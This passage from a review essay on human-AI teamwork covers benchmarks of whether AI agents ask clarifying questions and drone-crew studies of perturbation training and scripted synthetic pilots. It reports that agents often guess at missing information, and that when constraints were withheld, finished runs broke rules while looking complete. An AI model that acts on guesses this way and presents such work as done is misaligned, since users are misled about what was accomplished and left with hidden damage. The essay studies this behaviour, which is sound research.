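The framework's data come from 20 pairs of people searching for targets in a video game. A "spotter" had text descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and a "photographer" had binoculars but no descriptions. They talked over an audio channel during four eight-minute levels. A language model analysed the transcripts and found 1,447 discrepancies, more than two a minute for each pair. Most were omissions, and false or unsupported beliefs were rare. Partners in many pairs contradicted each other less as they gained experience, but their omissions were more stable.

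A pair's average number of discrepancies over the first three levels correlated at .56 with its number in the fourth. According to the paper, this may only mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. The evidence that discrepancies hurt performance is even weaker, since the paper compares the scores of just two teams, which earned 8 and 5 points out of 19. Many of the omissions may also have been harmless, but the harmful ones are a problem for any partner that relies on asking questions, because it can't easily ask about something it doesn't know exists.

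An agent could ask fewer questions if it could work out what its partner believes. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a dataset for testing this ability. Twenty-five pairs of people, communicating by text, did the Map Task, in which a guide has a map with a route on it and a follower tries to draw the same route on a map without one. Three times during the task, participants described what they thought the goal was, what their partner intended and the reasons for their own actions. Afterwards, they labelled every action in the same three ways, 2,987 actions in total.

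Half the guides could watch the follower draw. Pairs with these guides reported more agreement throughout the task, but their routes were no more accurate, with an average score of 0.65 against 0.67 for the other pairs. The study had too few pairs to rule out a modest benefit.

Chen and colleagues then asked language models to predict each participant's next labels. Four models without special training on the dataset, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, correctly predicted how followers saw their partner's understanding 67% to 76% of the time, and how guides saw it 34% to 58% of the time. People in the test sessions chose the label "understood and aligned" for about 65% of actions, so always predicting that label would have scored about 65% overall. The models did even worse at predicting people's reasons for their own actions, scoring 23% to 32% for guides.

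The models had also seen each participant's earlier labels, which a working agent would not have. The test covered only six sessions, so small differences between models mean little. But the models consistently did better on what partners had made public, such as the shared goal, than on private reasoning. It still seems safer for an agent to ask about private assumptions, like the manager's, than to guess them.

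### How often agents ask, and whether it helps

Language-model agents often guess at missing information instead of asking for it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents had a tool for questioning a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing information. In April, with all the information provided, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the programming tasks, the best model solved about one in ten.

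The scoring makes the drop look especially steep. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so one with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find them all only 13% of the time. But some agents missed most of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%.

Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task description but not explore the database. A round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of them.

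Newer agents also rarely asked for clarification in *AM-Bench*, an October 2026 test. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks unclear or left them out, and ran five models in each of four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it can see. Agents asked in roughly 10% of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. The effect on the work depended on what was missing.

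| Left out of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full information, but every finished run broke a rule that the agent had not been given. The danger is that the work looks complete. The shop manager would see a tidy newsletter list, but the damage would be in the billing records.

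The agents' questions went unanswered in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under full information. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents rarely ask about constraints, plausibly because a missing constraint doesn't stop the work as a missing goal does.

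In *SWE-Clar*, a second October benchmark (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agents did get answers. Its 100 tasks come from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client without limit, then had to write the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also tested performance without any questions and with the complete requirements.

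| Tasks solved | No questions | Questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking made a large difference. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 67% after asking. However, the instructions told the agents to clarify important details, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would have asked unprompted. The models also didn't always understand the answers they got. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained, the models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong.

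More questions are not always better. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that looks for disagreements among several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague or clear. Other methods that asked at a similar rate could be much worse at deciding when to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that a good question is one the user can answer and whose answer affects whether the task succeeds. The shop manager can say what counts as a duplicate, but may not know which database table the billing software reads.

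Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from everyday sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), so some gaps became apparent only after the agent had started. Anthropic cautions that the data can't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

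### Silence, new versions and lost context

If an agent starts work without asking a question, its user may conclude that it has understood the request. That conclusion is more reliable when the agent usually asks about serious gaps. Suppose 30 out of 100 requests contain such a gap. An agent that asks about the gap in 85% of those requests, and never asks otherwise, will start without a question on 74.5 requests on average, of which 4.5 (6%) will have a gap. If it asks in only 10% of them, it will start without a question on 97 requests, of which 27 (28%) will have a gap.

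The two agents' replies may look equally confident, because a language model can write a fluent acknowledgement whether or not its interpretation is correct. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to establish understanding and appeared to presume common ground. People may also make less effort with an AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

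A new version of an agent can change how safely a user can rely on its silence. A user who has worked with the first agent for months has good reason to trust its silence, but would be wrong to do so more than four times as often after switching to the second. As with updates to an adviser, the new agent might still be better at the work itself. An update to the surrounding software could have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. In AM-Bench, the same five models asked more than twice as often in one harness as in the others.

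Agents can also lose what earlier conversations established. A colleague who learned on Monday that "duplicate" means "same email address" would probably still know it on Thursday, but an agent that starts a new session has only what someone saved and what the software loads. In November 2026, Lindley and colleagues described how this affected three groups that were using or starting to use AI agents.

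In one scientific team, an agent asked structured questions one at a time before starting an analysis. The team often answered together, and once a question exposed a disagreement when three members gave three different answers. But much of the discussion that settled such disagreements never reached the files that the agents used. When work passed from one person to another, the files often recorded what the team had done but not why.

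Members of a seven-person machine-learning team thought they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and they often didn't notice until their next meeting. Agents made this worse by producing more work between meetings than any one person could follow. The researchers' shared folder held 186 meeting transcripts, but the goal files their agents consulted first often stayed the same when the team's thinking changed.

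Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a basis for acting together, acts on it, drifts apart in its understanding and has to rebuild that basis. They suggest rebuilding before "consequential moments", when an action depends on information that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. Deleting customer records is one example. The three cases illustrate how understanding drifts, but not how often.

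### Specifications and tests instead

Perhaps the agent doesn't need to share the manager's understanding if the instructions are complete and the manager can test the result. The manager could require that every email address on the old list appear exactly once on the new one, and that the billing records stay the same. An agent that passed both tests could not have dropped the son or damaged the billing records, even if its definition of a duplicate differed from the manager's.

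SWE-Clar is good evidence for this view, because both models did much better with complete requirements than after a conversation. Tests can also catch errors that no conversation would reveal. Each model could correctly explain, but failed to implement, between 6.1% and 7.8% of the requirements.

However, someone has to write the specification. Li and colleagues assembled their complete requirements from the original requests and from recorded conversations between the real clients and freelancers, so the agents that did best were using common ground that people had already built. HiL-Bench raises a further difficulty, since some details become apparent only once the work is under way and a client can't easily specify them in advance.

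Tests also cover only what their author thought of. The manager's two tests would not catch the customer who unsubscribed, since her email address would still appear exactly once. Specifications also go out of date unless someone updates them, as the unchanged goal files show.

Writing everything down also shifts the effort onto the person. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) reports that people who delegate long projects to an AI already write "railway track" instructions, because they doubt it can infer their intent or handle ambiguity. The same people wanted the AI to pause and discuss the request before acting. A full specification and a set of tests are probably worth the effort for a job that repeats every week, or one where a mistake would be serious. For a one-off job, it may take less effort to have the agent show a sample of what it is about to do. If the shop's agent had listed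 the matching records whose email addresses differed, the manager would probably have recognised the father and son as two people.

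## Drone crews: three ways to train for the unexpected

Written requirements and tests cover only the problems that someone foresaw. When an unforeseen problem disrupts a team's usual way of working, the team relies on its members to adjust to each other. *Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared three ways to prepare human drone crews for this. The experiment introduced perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a crew's coordination while its members are still learning the job.

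### The standard sequence and how each group trained

As in Bibyk and colleagues' study, each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer. Photographing a target normally takes three exchanges:

1. **Information.** The navigator tells the pilot the target's limits on speed, altitude and radius.
2. **Negotiation.** The pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude that are within the limits and suit the camera.
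3. **Feedback.** The photographer reports that the picture is good, and the pilot flies on.

The order matters. If the pilot and photographer negotiate before they receive the limits, they may agree on an altitude outside them. If the pilot leaves before the feedback arrives, the crew may have to turn back.

The researchers assigned 26 crews to three kinds of training. Each crew flew nine missions over two sessions, held 8 to 10 weeks apart. *Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), an earlier conference report on the experiment, calls two of the methods "process training" because they focus on how the crew coordinates. The third method, cross-training, focuses on what crew members know.

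- In procedural training, the researchers held crews to one rigid way of coordinating.
- In cross-training, they taught crew members each other's roles.
- In perturbation training, they restricted how members could interact, so that crews had to coordinate in different ways.

In the ASU News article *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, Cooke described the disturbances as roadblocks such as system or communications breakdowns. Suppose the channel from the navigator to the pilot fails. The navigator could send the limits to the photographer, who could pass them on. A pilot who has only drilled the standard sequence may keep waiting for the navigator. A cross-trained pilot knows what the navigator would have sent, but may never have had to get it from someone else. A perturbation-trained crew has practised working around such problems.

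### What the crews scored

Three of the nine missions were critical tests of how well crews adapted to novel situations. Each crew's score was a composite based on how many targets it processed accurately.

| Critical test | Perturbation-trained crews | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 500 | 459, the other crews combined | p = .085 |
| High workload | 442 | 380, the other crews combined | p = .012 |
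| After the break | 380 | 436, the cross-trained crews | Not significant |

Perturbation-trained crews scored about 9% higher than the others in the first test and 16% higher under high workload. Cross-trained crews scored highest on average after the break. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen conclude that procedural training produced the least adaptive crews. Cooke told ASU News that perturbation training's success was somewhat surprising because cross-training is so common that many people assume it is the best way to train an adaptive team.

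The high-workload result is the more convincing of the two. The researchers counted a difference as significant if p was below .10, twice the usual .05. At that threshold, three independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result 27% of the time even if the kind of training made no difference. A stricter rule would divide .05 among the three tests and require p below about .017 in each, which the high-workload result would meet but the first result would not.

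Combining the other crews also makes it harder to tell which method perturbation training beat. Suppose that under high workload the cross-trained crews averaged 420 and the procedural crews 340. With equal numbers of each, the combined average would be 380, as in the table, but most of the 62-point gap would come from the procedural crews' low scores. Perturbation training might then be only slightly better than cross-training, and the main lesson would be to avoid rigid drilling. There is some support for this in the 2007 report, where rigidly drilled crews did significantly worse in one of the missions after the break.

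After the break, the cross-trained crews led by 56 points. This difference was not significant, although a smaller one of 41 points was significant in the first test. With fewer than nine crews per group on average, a real 56-point difference could easily go undetected. It is therefore still unclear which of the two methods is better for a crew that has to use its training months later.

The kind of training also had no significant overall effect on performance. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts an advantage when the usual coordination fails, not on every mission. But the case for perturbation training therefore depends on two particular tests, one of which is weak.

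### Why disturbed practice might transfer

The psychologists Richard Schmidt and Robert Bjork argued in 1992 that varied practice can make people perform worse during training but better later, especially when the task changes. For example, someone who practises throwing a ball at a target from several distances misses more at first than someone who always throws from the same spot and can learn to repeat one movement. But they have to learn how the throw depends on the distance, and can use that knowledge from a spot they have never tried. Trainers who judge methods by scores during practice may therefore choose the wrong one.

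Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen apply the idea to coordination. A crew that will have to vary how its members work together after training should have to do so during training too. A crew that always succeeds with one sequence of messages never finds out which parts of the sequence are essential. If the crew sometimes has to send the limits by another route, its members may learn that the pilot needs them in time but can get them from anyone.

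Starting the disturbances early may also help. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, describe a team as a system that gradually settles into a pattern of behaviour. A disturbance is unlikely to move a very stable system to a new pattern, but it can have a large effect on one that is still settling. A crew that has flown the same way for months may therefore go back to its old routine once a broken channel works again, while a new crew may build its workarounds into its routine.

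They compare good coordination to balancing a rod upright on one hand. The hand's movements look erratic, but the rod would fall without them. Similarly, a drone crew's timing of information, negotiation and feedback drifts in one direction over a few targets, and the crew corrects the drift over a longer stretch. Varying the details can therefore help keep the work as a whole on course.

High workload seems to strain this adaptability. In another study of drone crews, researchers measured how closely remarks in a crew's conversation related to remarks made much earlier. These long-range connections strengthened over the first four missions, then weakened in the fifth, when the workload rose. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues suggest that the crews may have begun to communicate more as they had when they were beginners. If so, a busy mission can test adaptability even when the targets are all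 of a familiar kind.

These results don't show how general the benefit is. Perturbation training might give crews a stock of specific workarounds, which would help only if the new problem resembles an old one. Or it might teach them to notice sooner that a routine has failed and look for another, which could help with almost any problem. The 2007 report complicates the second explanation because it describes process-trained crews, including those that had drilled a rigid procedure, as coordinating flexibly after the break. If that description is right, flexible coordination can't be enough for a high score, because the rigidly drilled crews still did worse in one of the missions that followed.

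### What members know and how they interact

The experiment bears on the dispute over whether a team's success depends more on what its members know or on how they interact. Cross-training makes members' models of their team more similar, so it should work well if knowledge matters more. If interaction matters more, trainers should train interaction directly.

Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive team cognition*, take the second view. Their theory makes three claims:

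- Team cognition is an activity, not a property or a product. On this view, the drone crew's thinking happens in the exchanges about a target and is not stored in its members' heads beforehand.
- Researchers should measure it in the team as a whole, not by averaging what each member knows.
- It is inseparable from its context. The same message can help on a quiet mission and distract the pilot on a busy one.

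The training experiment appears to support them. Cross-training raised shared teamwork knowledge (.87 against .78), but perturbation-trained crews did better in two of the three critical tests, while cross-trained crews had the highest average in the third. Knowing more about each other's roles was therefore not enough to produce the best performance. Perturbation training may also have taught members things that the knowledge test didn't measure, such as whom to ask when a channel fails.

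Earlier work with the simulator supports the same conclusion. Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports that as crews gained experience, their performance and interaction improved but their knowledge didn't. Their knowledge changed mostly around the first mission, while their scores kept rising for about four missions. However, all the members had learned their own jobs to a set standard before the first mission, which may have left little for a general knowledge test to detect. A pilot might learn something useful about a teammate on the third mission, such as that the photographer always wants a second pass, but ratings of how altitude relates to picture sharpness would not reveal it.

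Some of the evidence fits neither side's account well. Cooke, DeJoode and colleagues found that working apart rather than in one place changed what crew members knew and how they interacted, but not how well they performed. Crews can apparently make up for some changes in knowledge or interaction. The same researchers also tested five expert teams that had long worked together over networks, for example in online video games, and several learned the drone task unusually fast. These teams may have brought habits of coordination with them, but with only five teams it is hard to rule out that they were simply good at simulators.

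### Crews that change members

If a shared history makes a crew better, changing its members should make it worse. Cooke describes an experiment that tested this with 39 crews. Everyone flew five missions, took a break of either 3 to 5 or 10 to 13 weeks, and then flew three more. About half the crews kept the same members, and the rest combined people who had trained in different crews.

Mixed crews performed worse after the break, and so did crews that stayed together but had the longer break. But teamwork ratings rose after the break only in the mixed crews, although members' knowledge had not changed. Cooke considers this unexpected and takes it as support for the interactive account.

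Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke (2010), in *Team coordination dynamics*, looked more closely at how intact and mixed crews coordinated. They combined the times of the three exchanges at each target into one score, followed it from target to target, and introduced roadblocks. The mixed crews' coordination was more stable, and more stable crews overcame more of the roadblocks. Stable coordination could still be flexible, since the mixed crews tried a range of ways to coordinate without needing to correct themselves. The researchers conclude that crews without a long history together were more adaptive.

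One plausible explanation is that changing teammates works like a perturbation. If a navigator is used to giving speed first and the new pilot expects altitude first, they have to agree on an order. Their old routines no longer fit, so each pays more attention to what the other needs. In the terms used for human-AI teams, this is practice under partner shift, and it seems to have helped crews handle a shift in the environment too. That would be useful for training, but the result comes from one simulated task. The drop in scores also shows that a crew shouldn't change members just before an important mission.

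Familiarity has advantages too. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research on teams under stress, describes a study of naval cadets who had all received cross-training. Teams whose members knew each other's skills seemed better at noticing changes in the team and their teammates. Knowing how a pilot normally behaves makes it easier to see when something is wrong. A mixed crew may change its routine more readily but be slower to notice that one member is struggling.

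Research on emergency services also favours the shared-knowledge side. *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes* concerns dispatchers and paramedics who work in different places. Coordinating mechanisms, which include shared mental models, mattered more than team processes. The paper recommends cross-training, but only after trainers decide which kind of shared model a team lacks. Dispatchers and paramedics can rarely watch each other work, so knowing each other's jobs beforehand may help them more than it helps a drone crew in constant contact.

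### Later tests with human teams

A later, larger study did not support the idea that practice with disruption prepares teams for new disruption. In *Shedding Light on Team Adaptation*, Georganta, Stracke and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 288 people to 72 four-person teams, which played a simplified version of the board game *Space Alert*. Each team had seven one-minute phases to destroy an enemy attacking its spaceship, and each member could make one move per phase.

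After a trial round, half the teams played three rounds with a different disruption in each: fewer resources, the loss of team members, and a new way of operating the guns. The other half played three ordinary rounds. Then all the teams faced a new disruption, a stronger enemy. Practising with disruptions made almost no difference to the final scores. The researchers also used videos to rate how well each team assessed the situation, planned, acted and learned from its mistakes. Teams with higher ratings scored better, but teams that had practised with disruptions did not get significantly higher ratings.

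This is good evidence against a large, general benefit, since the experiment had nearly three times as many teams as the drone study, but it can't rule out a modest one. Teams averaged 3.14 points out of 4 in the last round, which left limited room for improvement, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.4 points. Georganta and colleagues also suggest that a fourth disruption may have tired the teams that had already dealt with three.

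Differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The spaceship teams sat face to face, so a disruption never stopped them from talking, whereas perturbation training restricts the interaction itself. The spaceship teams that played ordinary rounds were also free to coordinate as they liked, while some of the comparison crews in the drone experiment had been held to a rigid procedure. If much of the advantage of perturbation training comes from avoiding that rigidity, that advantage should shrink when the alternative is ordinary practice, which is what Georganta and colleagues found.

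A second experiment, in which 72 three-person teams designed marketing posters, compared two kinds of disruption. Some teams first dealt with a loss of resources, and others with a change inside the team. Neither group handled the next disruption better than the other.

Cross-training has had modest success in medicine. In *Effects of Cross-Training on Medical Teams' Teamwork and Collaboration*, researchers randomly assigned physician-pharmacist pairs to train in each other's role or in their own. Teamwork improved by 6.11% in the cross-trained pairs and 3.24% in the others. But the pairs were tested in their usual roles, so the result mainly concerns general teamwork rather than adaptation to a new kind of problem.

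There is even less evidence on whether the cross-trained drone crews' lead after the break was real. Arthur and colleagues (2025) describe research on how team skills decay as very limited. They trained 27 three-person teams and brought participants back after an average of 73 days, about as long as the drone crews' break, but they compared individual with team performance rather than different kinds of team training.

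## Drone crews with an artificial pilot

The crews in those experiments were all human. Several of the same researchers worked with the US Air Force Research Laboratory on the synthetic teammate project, which put an artificial pilot in the drone simulator. The pilot was meant to be a full member of the crew, exchanging text messages with a human navigator and a human photographer.

The laboratory built the pilot in ACT-R, a software model of human memory, perception and action, years before today's language models. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspellings. But it couldn't interpret everything people might type, so the researchers gave its teammates a template for their messages.

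In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of crew, ten of each. The first had the artificial pilot, the second had an inexperienced human pilot, and the third had an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script for good coordination by asking for information and passing it on at the right times. Each crew flew five missions. The average scores below come from an earlier report on the experiment, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016). Every score starts at 1,000 and falls with mistakes or delays.

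| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Efficiency at each target | Pilot's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 293 | 820 | 608 |
| Inexperienced person | 249 | 866 | 765 |
| Expert | 398 | 939 | 854 |

Crews with the artificial pilot did about as well over a whole mission as crews with an inexperienced human pilot, and the 44-point difference was not significant. But the crews with the artificial pilot were less efficient at the targets, where a crew has to coordinate most closely. Crews with the expert did best on every measure and were also much better at handling surprises, such as a new target mid-mission.

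The artificial pilot flew well when its partners were simple programs. In 120 test runs with them, it scored an average of 889, higher than the human pilots' average. With human teammates it averaged 608, and its score fell over the first four missions. In four missions it stopped interacting, even when its teammates sent clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated the crew scores for those missions as missing and estimated them statistically, so the crews' average of 293 probably understates the harm.

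### How a quiet pilot affects its crew

Researchers on the project distinguish between pushing information (sending it unasked) and pulling it (requesting it). Crews with the expert pilot averaged 25.5 status updates, compared with 19.3 for crews with an inexperienced pilot and 14.9 for crews with the artificial one. Members of crews with an inexperienced pilot asked each other fewer questions as they gained experience, down from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, presumably because they had learned what their teammates would need. In crews with the artificial pilot, the number of questions stayed between 5 and 6.

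Cooke and colleagues describe the artificial pilot's crews as pulling more than pushing. Their counts suggest that these crews simply did less of both.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) attributes the difference to entrainment, in which teammates adopt each other's rhythm and habits. The artificial pilot could request what it needed, but it couldn't anticipate what its teammates needed or when. By this account, its teammates then became less forthcoming too, while the expert had the opposite effect.

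The comparison is weak evidence for this because the people working with the artificial pilot also had a message template, which may have discouraged them from volunteering information. A pilot that sends few messages also lowers the crew's total, even if the other members send as many as before.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke also measured how predictable the pattern of messages was. It was rigid with the artificial pilot, erratic with the inexperienced one and somewhere in between with the expert, whose crews performed best. But their measure counts silence as a pattern. In their example of a crew with the artificial pilot, the predictable stretches tended to be those when nobody was writing, so the pattern may have been rigid partly because these crews were quiet.

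### Believing that the pilot is artificial

People might also coordinate differently just because they think a teammate is a machine. To test this, Cooke and colleagues ran 20 all-human crews of three, but told the navigator and photographer in half of them that the pilot was synthetic.

The two groups had almost the same average mission score (256 and 259). People who thought the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a team member and were keener to work with it again. They also made more suggestions, 696 against 511, though the overall difference was not significant. This does not fit the early impression reported in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) that crews ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely.

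A later analysis in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* did find that crews that believed the pilot was synthetic planned less and were less efficient at the targets. This belief may therefore explain some of the difference between human crews and crews with an actual synthetic pilot. However, it is unclear how many people held it. When the researchers asked afterwards, 90% of those who had been told that the pilot was synthetic said they had suspected a human. Cooke and colleagues point out that the question was leading, since it may have revealed that the pilot was human.

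### Training crews for a pilot that fails

Later experiments used this kind of deception to study failures. In the "Wizard of Oz" method, a hidden person plays the part of a machine. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) used it with 30 crews in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. In each crew, two participants worked with a hidden experimenter who followed a script as the "synthetic" pilot. The script let the researchers produce the same failures for every crew, which would be hard with a working agent.

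Ten crews received each kind of training, which consisted of half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission:

- In coordination training, the pilot modelled prompt communication. It waited only 20 seconds before sending or requesting important information, instead of the usual 60. The slides also explained what information each crew member had and encouraged people to share it.
- In calibration training, the slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted the crew to send the message again.
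- Control training covered the basics of the task, with the standard pilot.

All the crews then flew five missions with the standard pilot, and failures began after the first mission. In equipment failures, for instance, the photographer lost flight data or could no longer message the pilot. In agent failures, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, applied the wrong speed and altitude, or flew towards an enemy position while wrongly reporting that it was on course. To overcome a failure, a crew generally had to get a good photograph within several minutes.

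Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with agent failures. They based this on a comparison of the three most effective and three least effective crews in an earlier experiment.

### What the training changed

One of their measures was the anticipation ratio:

$$\text{anticipation ratio}=\frac{\text{information sent}}{\text{information requested}}$$

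A crew that sends 30 pieces of information and requests 15 has a ratio of 2. A higher ratio suggests that members know what their teammates need before anyone asks. But a crew that sends 6 and requests 2 has a ratio of 3, although it hardly communicates. In the earlier experiment, crews with the artificial pilot would have a ratio of about 2.6, counting only status updates and questions, with questions averaged over the first and last missions. Crews with an inexperienced human pilot would have a ratio of about 1.8, even though they were more efficient at the targets. The ratio is therefore more informative alongside a measure of performance, which Johnson and colleagues also collected.

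| Measure | Coordination training, against control | Calibration training, against control |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = .030) | No significant difference |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher (p = .007) | No significant difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = .024) | No improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
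| Trust in the pilot after the last mission (one question) | No significant difference | Higher (p = .002) |

Coordination training helped crews handle the artificial pilot's failures but not equipment failures, the reverse of the prediction. This makes sense because when the pilot misunderstood a message or used the wrong settings, the crew had to keep supplying the right information, which coordination training had taught them to do promptly. When the photographer's link to the pilot failed, sending information sooner didn't help, because the photographer had to send it through the navigator, which no group had practised.

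The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group faced only 30 agent failures, three per crew, and the researchers had not predicted the benefit. The evidence on efficiency is also weaker than its p-value suggests, because the test counted hundreds of targets as independent observations, although they came from only 30 crews.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the benefit to entrainment, and their experiment is better evidence for this than the earlier one. The pilot followed the same script for every crew after training, so the differences must have come from what the people had learned. The crews also faced, in effect, a mild partner shift, because they practised with a quick pilot and then worked with a slower one. But people may also have learned from the slides, which told them what information their teammates had. This is the kind of teamwork knowledge that cross-training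 provides. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Coordination training was designed as an alternative to perturbation training, so the experiment did not test perturbation training. Coordination training did not help crews with equipment failures. The theory behind perturbation training would predict this result, because the crews had practised one routine and then needed another. Johnson and colleagues recommend studying both perturbation training and cross-training in crews with artificial members.

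In an earlier experiment with a hidden pilot, twenty crews flew ten missions and met failures in nine of them. According to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, the crews overcame more of the equipment failures but fewer of the agent failures as the missions went on. Repeated disruption may have taught people to work around broken equipment but not a failing agent. However, the experiment had no comparison group without failures, and the failures varied from mission to mission.

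### Trust without better performance

After calibration training, people's agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" stayed about the same from the first mission to the last, although the pilot had failed repeatedly in between. Training had no significant effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

Trust can stay steady without being well calibrated, that is, without matching the pilot's reliability. Someone who expected failures from the start has no reason to trust the pilot less when they occur, but may still trust it too much. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's trust with the pilot's reliability, for example by asking people to predict when the pilot would fail.

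Better calibration may also have had little chance to improve performance. Only the artificial pilot could fly the aircraft, so a crew that distrusted it had to keep trying or give up. Someone who knows when an AI adviser is likely to be wrong can override it, but these crews could not override the pilot.

*Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019), another hidden-pilot experiment, found that low-performing crews trusted the agent less than the other crews did. This doesn't show that more trust would have helped them, since crews may lose trust in the agent because their missions go badly.

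### Measuring how crews recover

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues measured how quickly crews changed their behaviour after a failure, because counting the failures a crew overcomes reveals little about how it overcame them. They used two hidden-pilot experiments, one with 22 crews and the other with the 30 crews from the training experiment.

The simulator recorded nearly 40 signals every second, covering messages, controls and the aircraft itself. Each combination of signals counted as one state of the whole system. Grimm and colleagues then calculated the variety of states, or entropy, over a moving two-minute window:

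$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the window that the system spent in state $i$. If it stayed in one state throughout, $H$ is 0. If it divided its time equally among four states, $H$ is 2. After each failure, the researchers timed how long entropy took to reach an unusual level, to peak and to return to normal.

Entropy was higher during failures than during routine flying in both experiments, but the increase was no larger in the better crews. A crew can try many things after a failure without finding one that works, so greater variety alone is a poor sign of successful adaptation.

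How quickly the aircraft's behaviour changed and settled had a mixed relationship with performance. During agent failures in the first experiment, crews tended to be more efficient at the affected target when this happened sooner, with correlations of about −.33. During equipment failures, 13 of the 18 significant correlations with performance went the other way, although all were weak. Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 correlations for that experiment, and about ten would pass the usual significance threshold by chance if none of the relationships were real. They acknowledge that the large number makes the results hard to interpret.

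They also scored resilience as a crew's efficiency at the target after a failure minus its efficiency at the target the failure affected. Efficiencies of 622 and then 935 give a score of 313, while 938 and then 974 give only 36. The second result is clearly better, because the failure did hardly any harm. A crew that performed badly at both targets would also get a low score, so researchers need to look at both results as well as the difference.

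The analysis doesn't show which training made crews more resilient. Grimm and colleagues favour coordination training because, in crews that received it, the speed at which communication changed was related to performance during both equipment and agent failures. But a correlation within one group can't show whether that group did better than another. During equipment failures, coordination-trained crews with higher mission scores also took longer to change their communication, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

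*Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* (Arya Yadav, Bracken and colleagues, 2025) describes a system intended to give instructors automatic assessments of teams during simulation training.

### What a hidden person can stand in for

The Wizard of Oz method is well suited to studying how people respond to a particular behaviour, because researchers can change one habit of the pilot, such as how long it waits before sending information, and keep everything else the same. Cooke argues that the method lets the needs of teams guide the development of agents, since researchers can test a behaviour before anyone builds it.

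The study can't show whether a real agent would behave that way, because the expert and the coordination-training pilot were both people following scripts. A working system would have to recognise for itself when a teammate needed something, which the artificial pilot built in ACT-R could not do reliably. A language model would have less trouble with ordinary messages, but its timing could still be poor.

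The method also can't show how often real agents fail, or in what ways. Johnson and colleagues' pilot sometimes failed by repeating a question, which is easy to notice, whereas language-model agents often guess at missing information and carry on. The pilot also didn't learn, so people who worked out how to deal with it didn't have to adjust to a changing partner.

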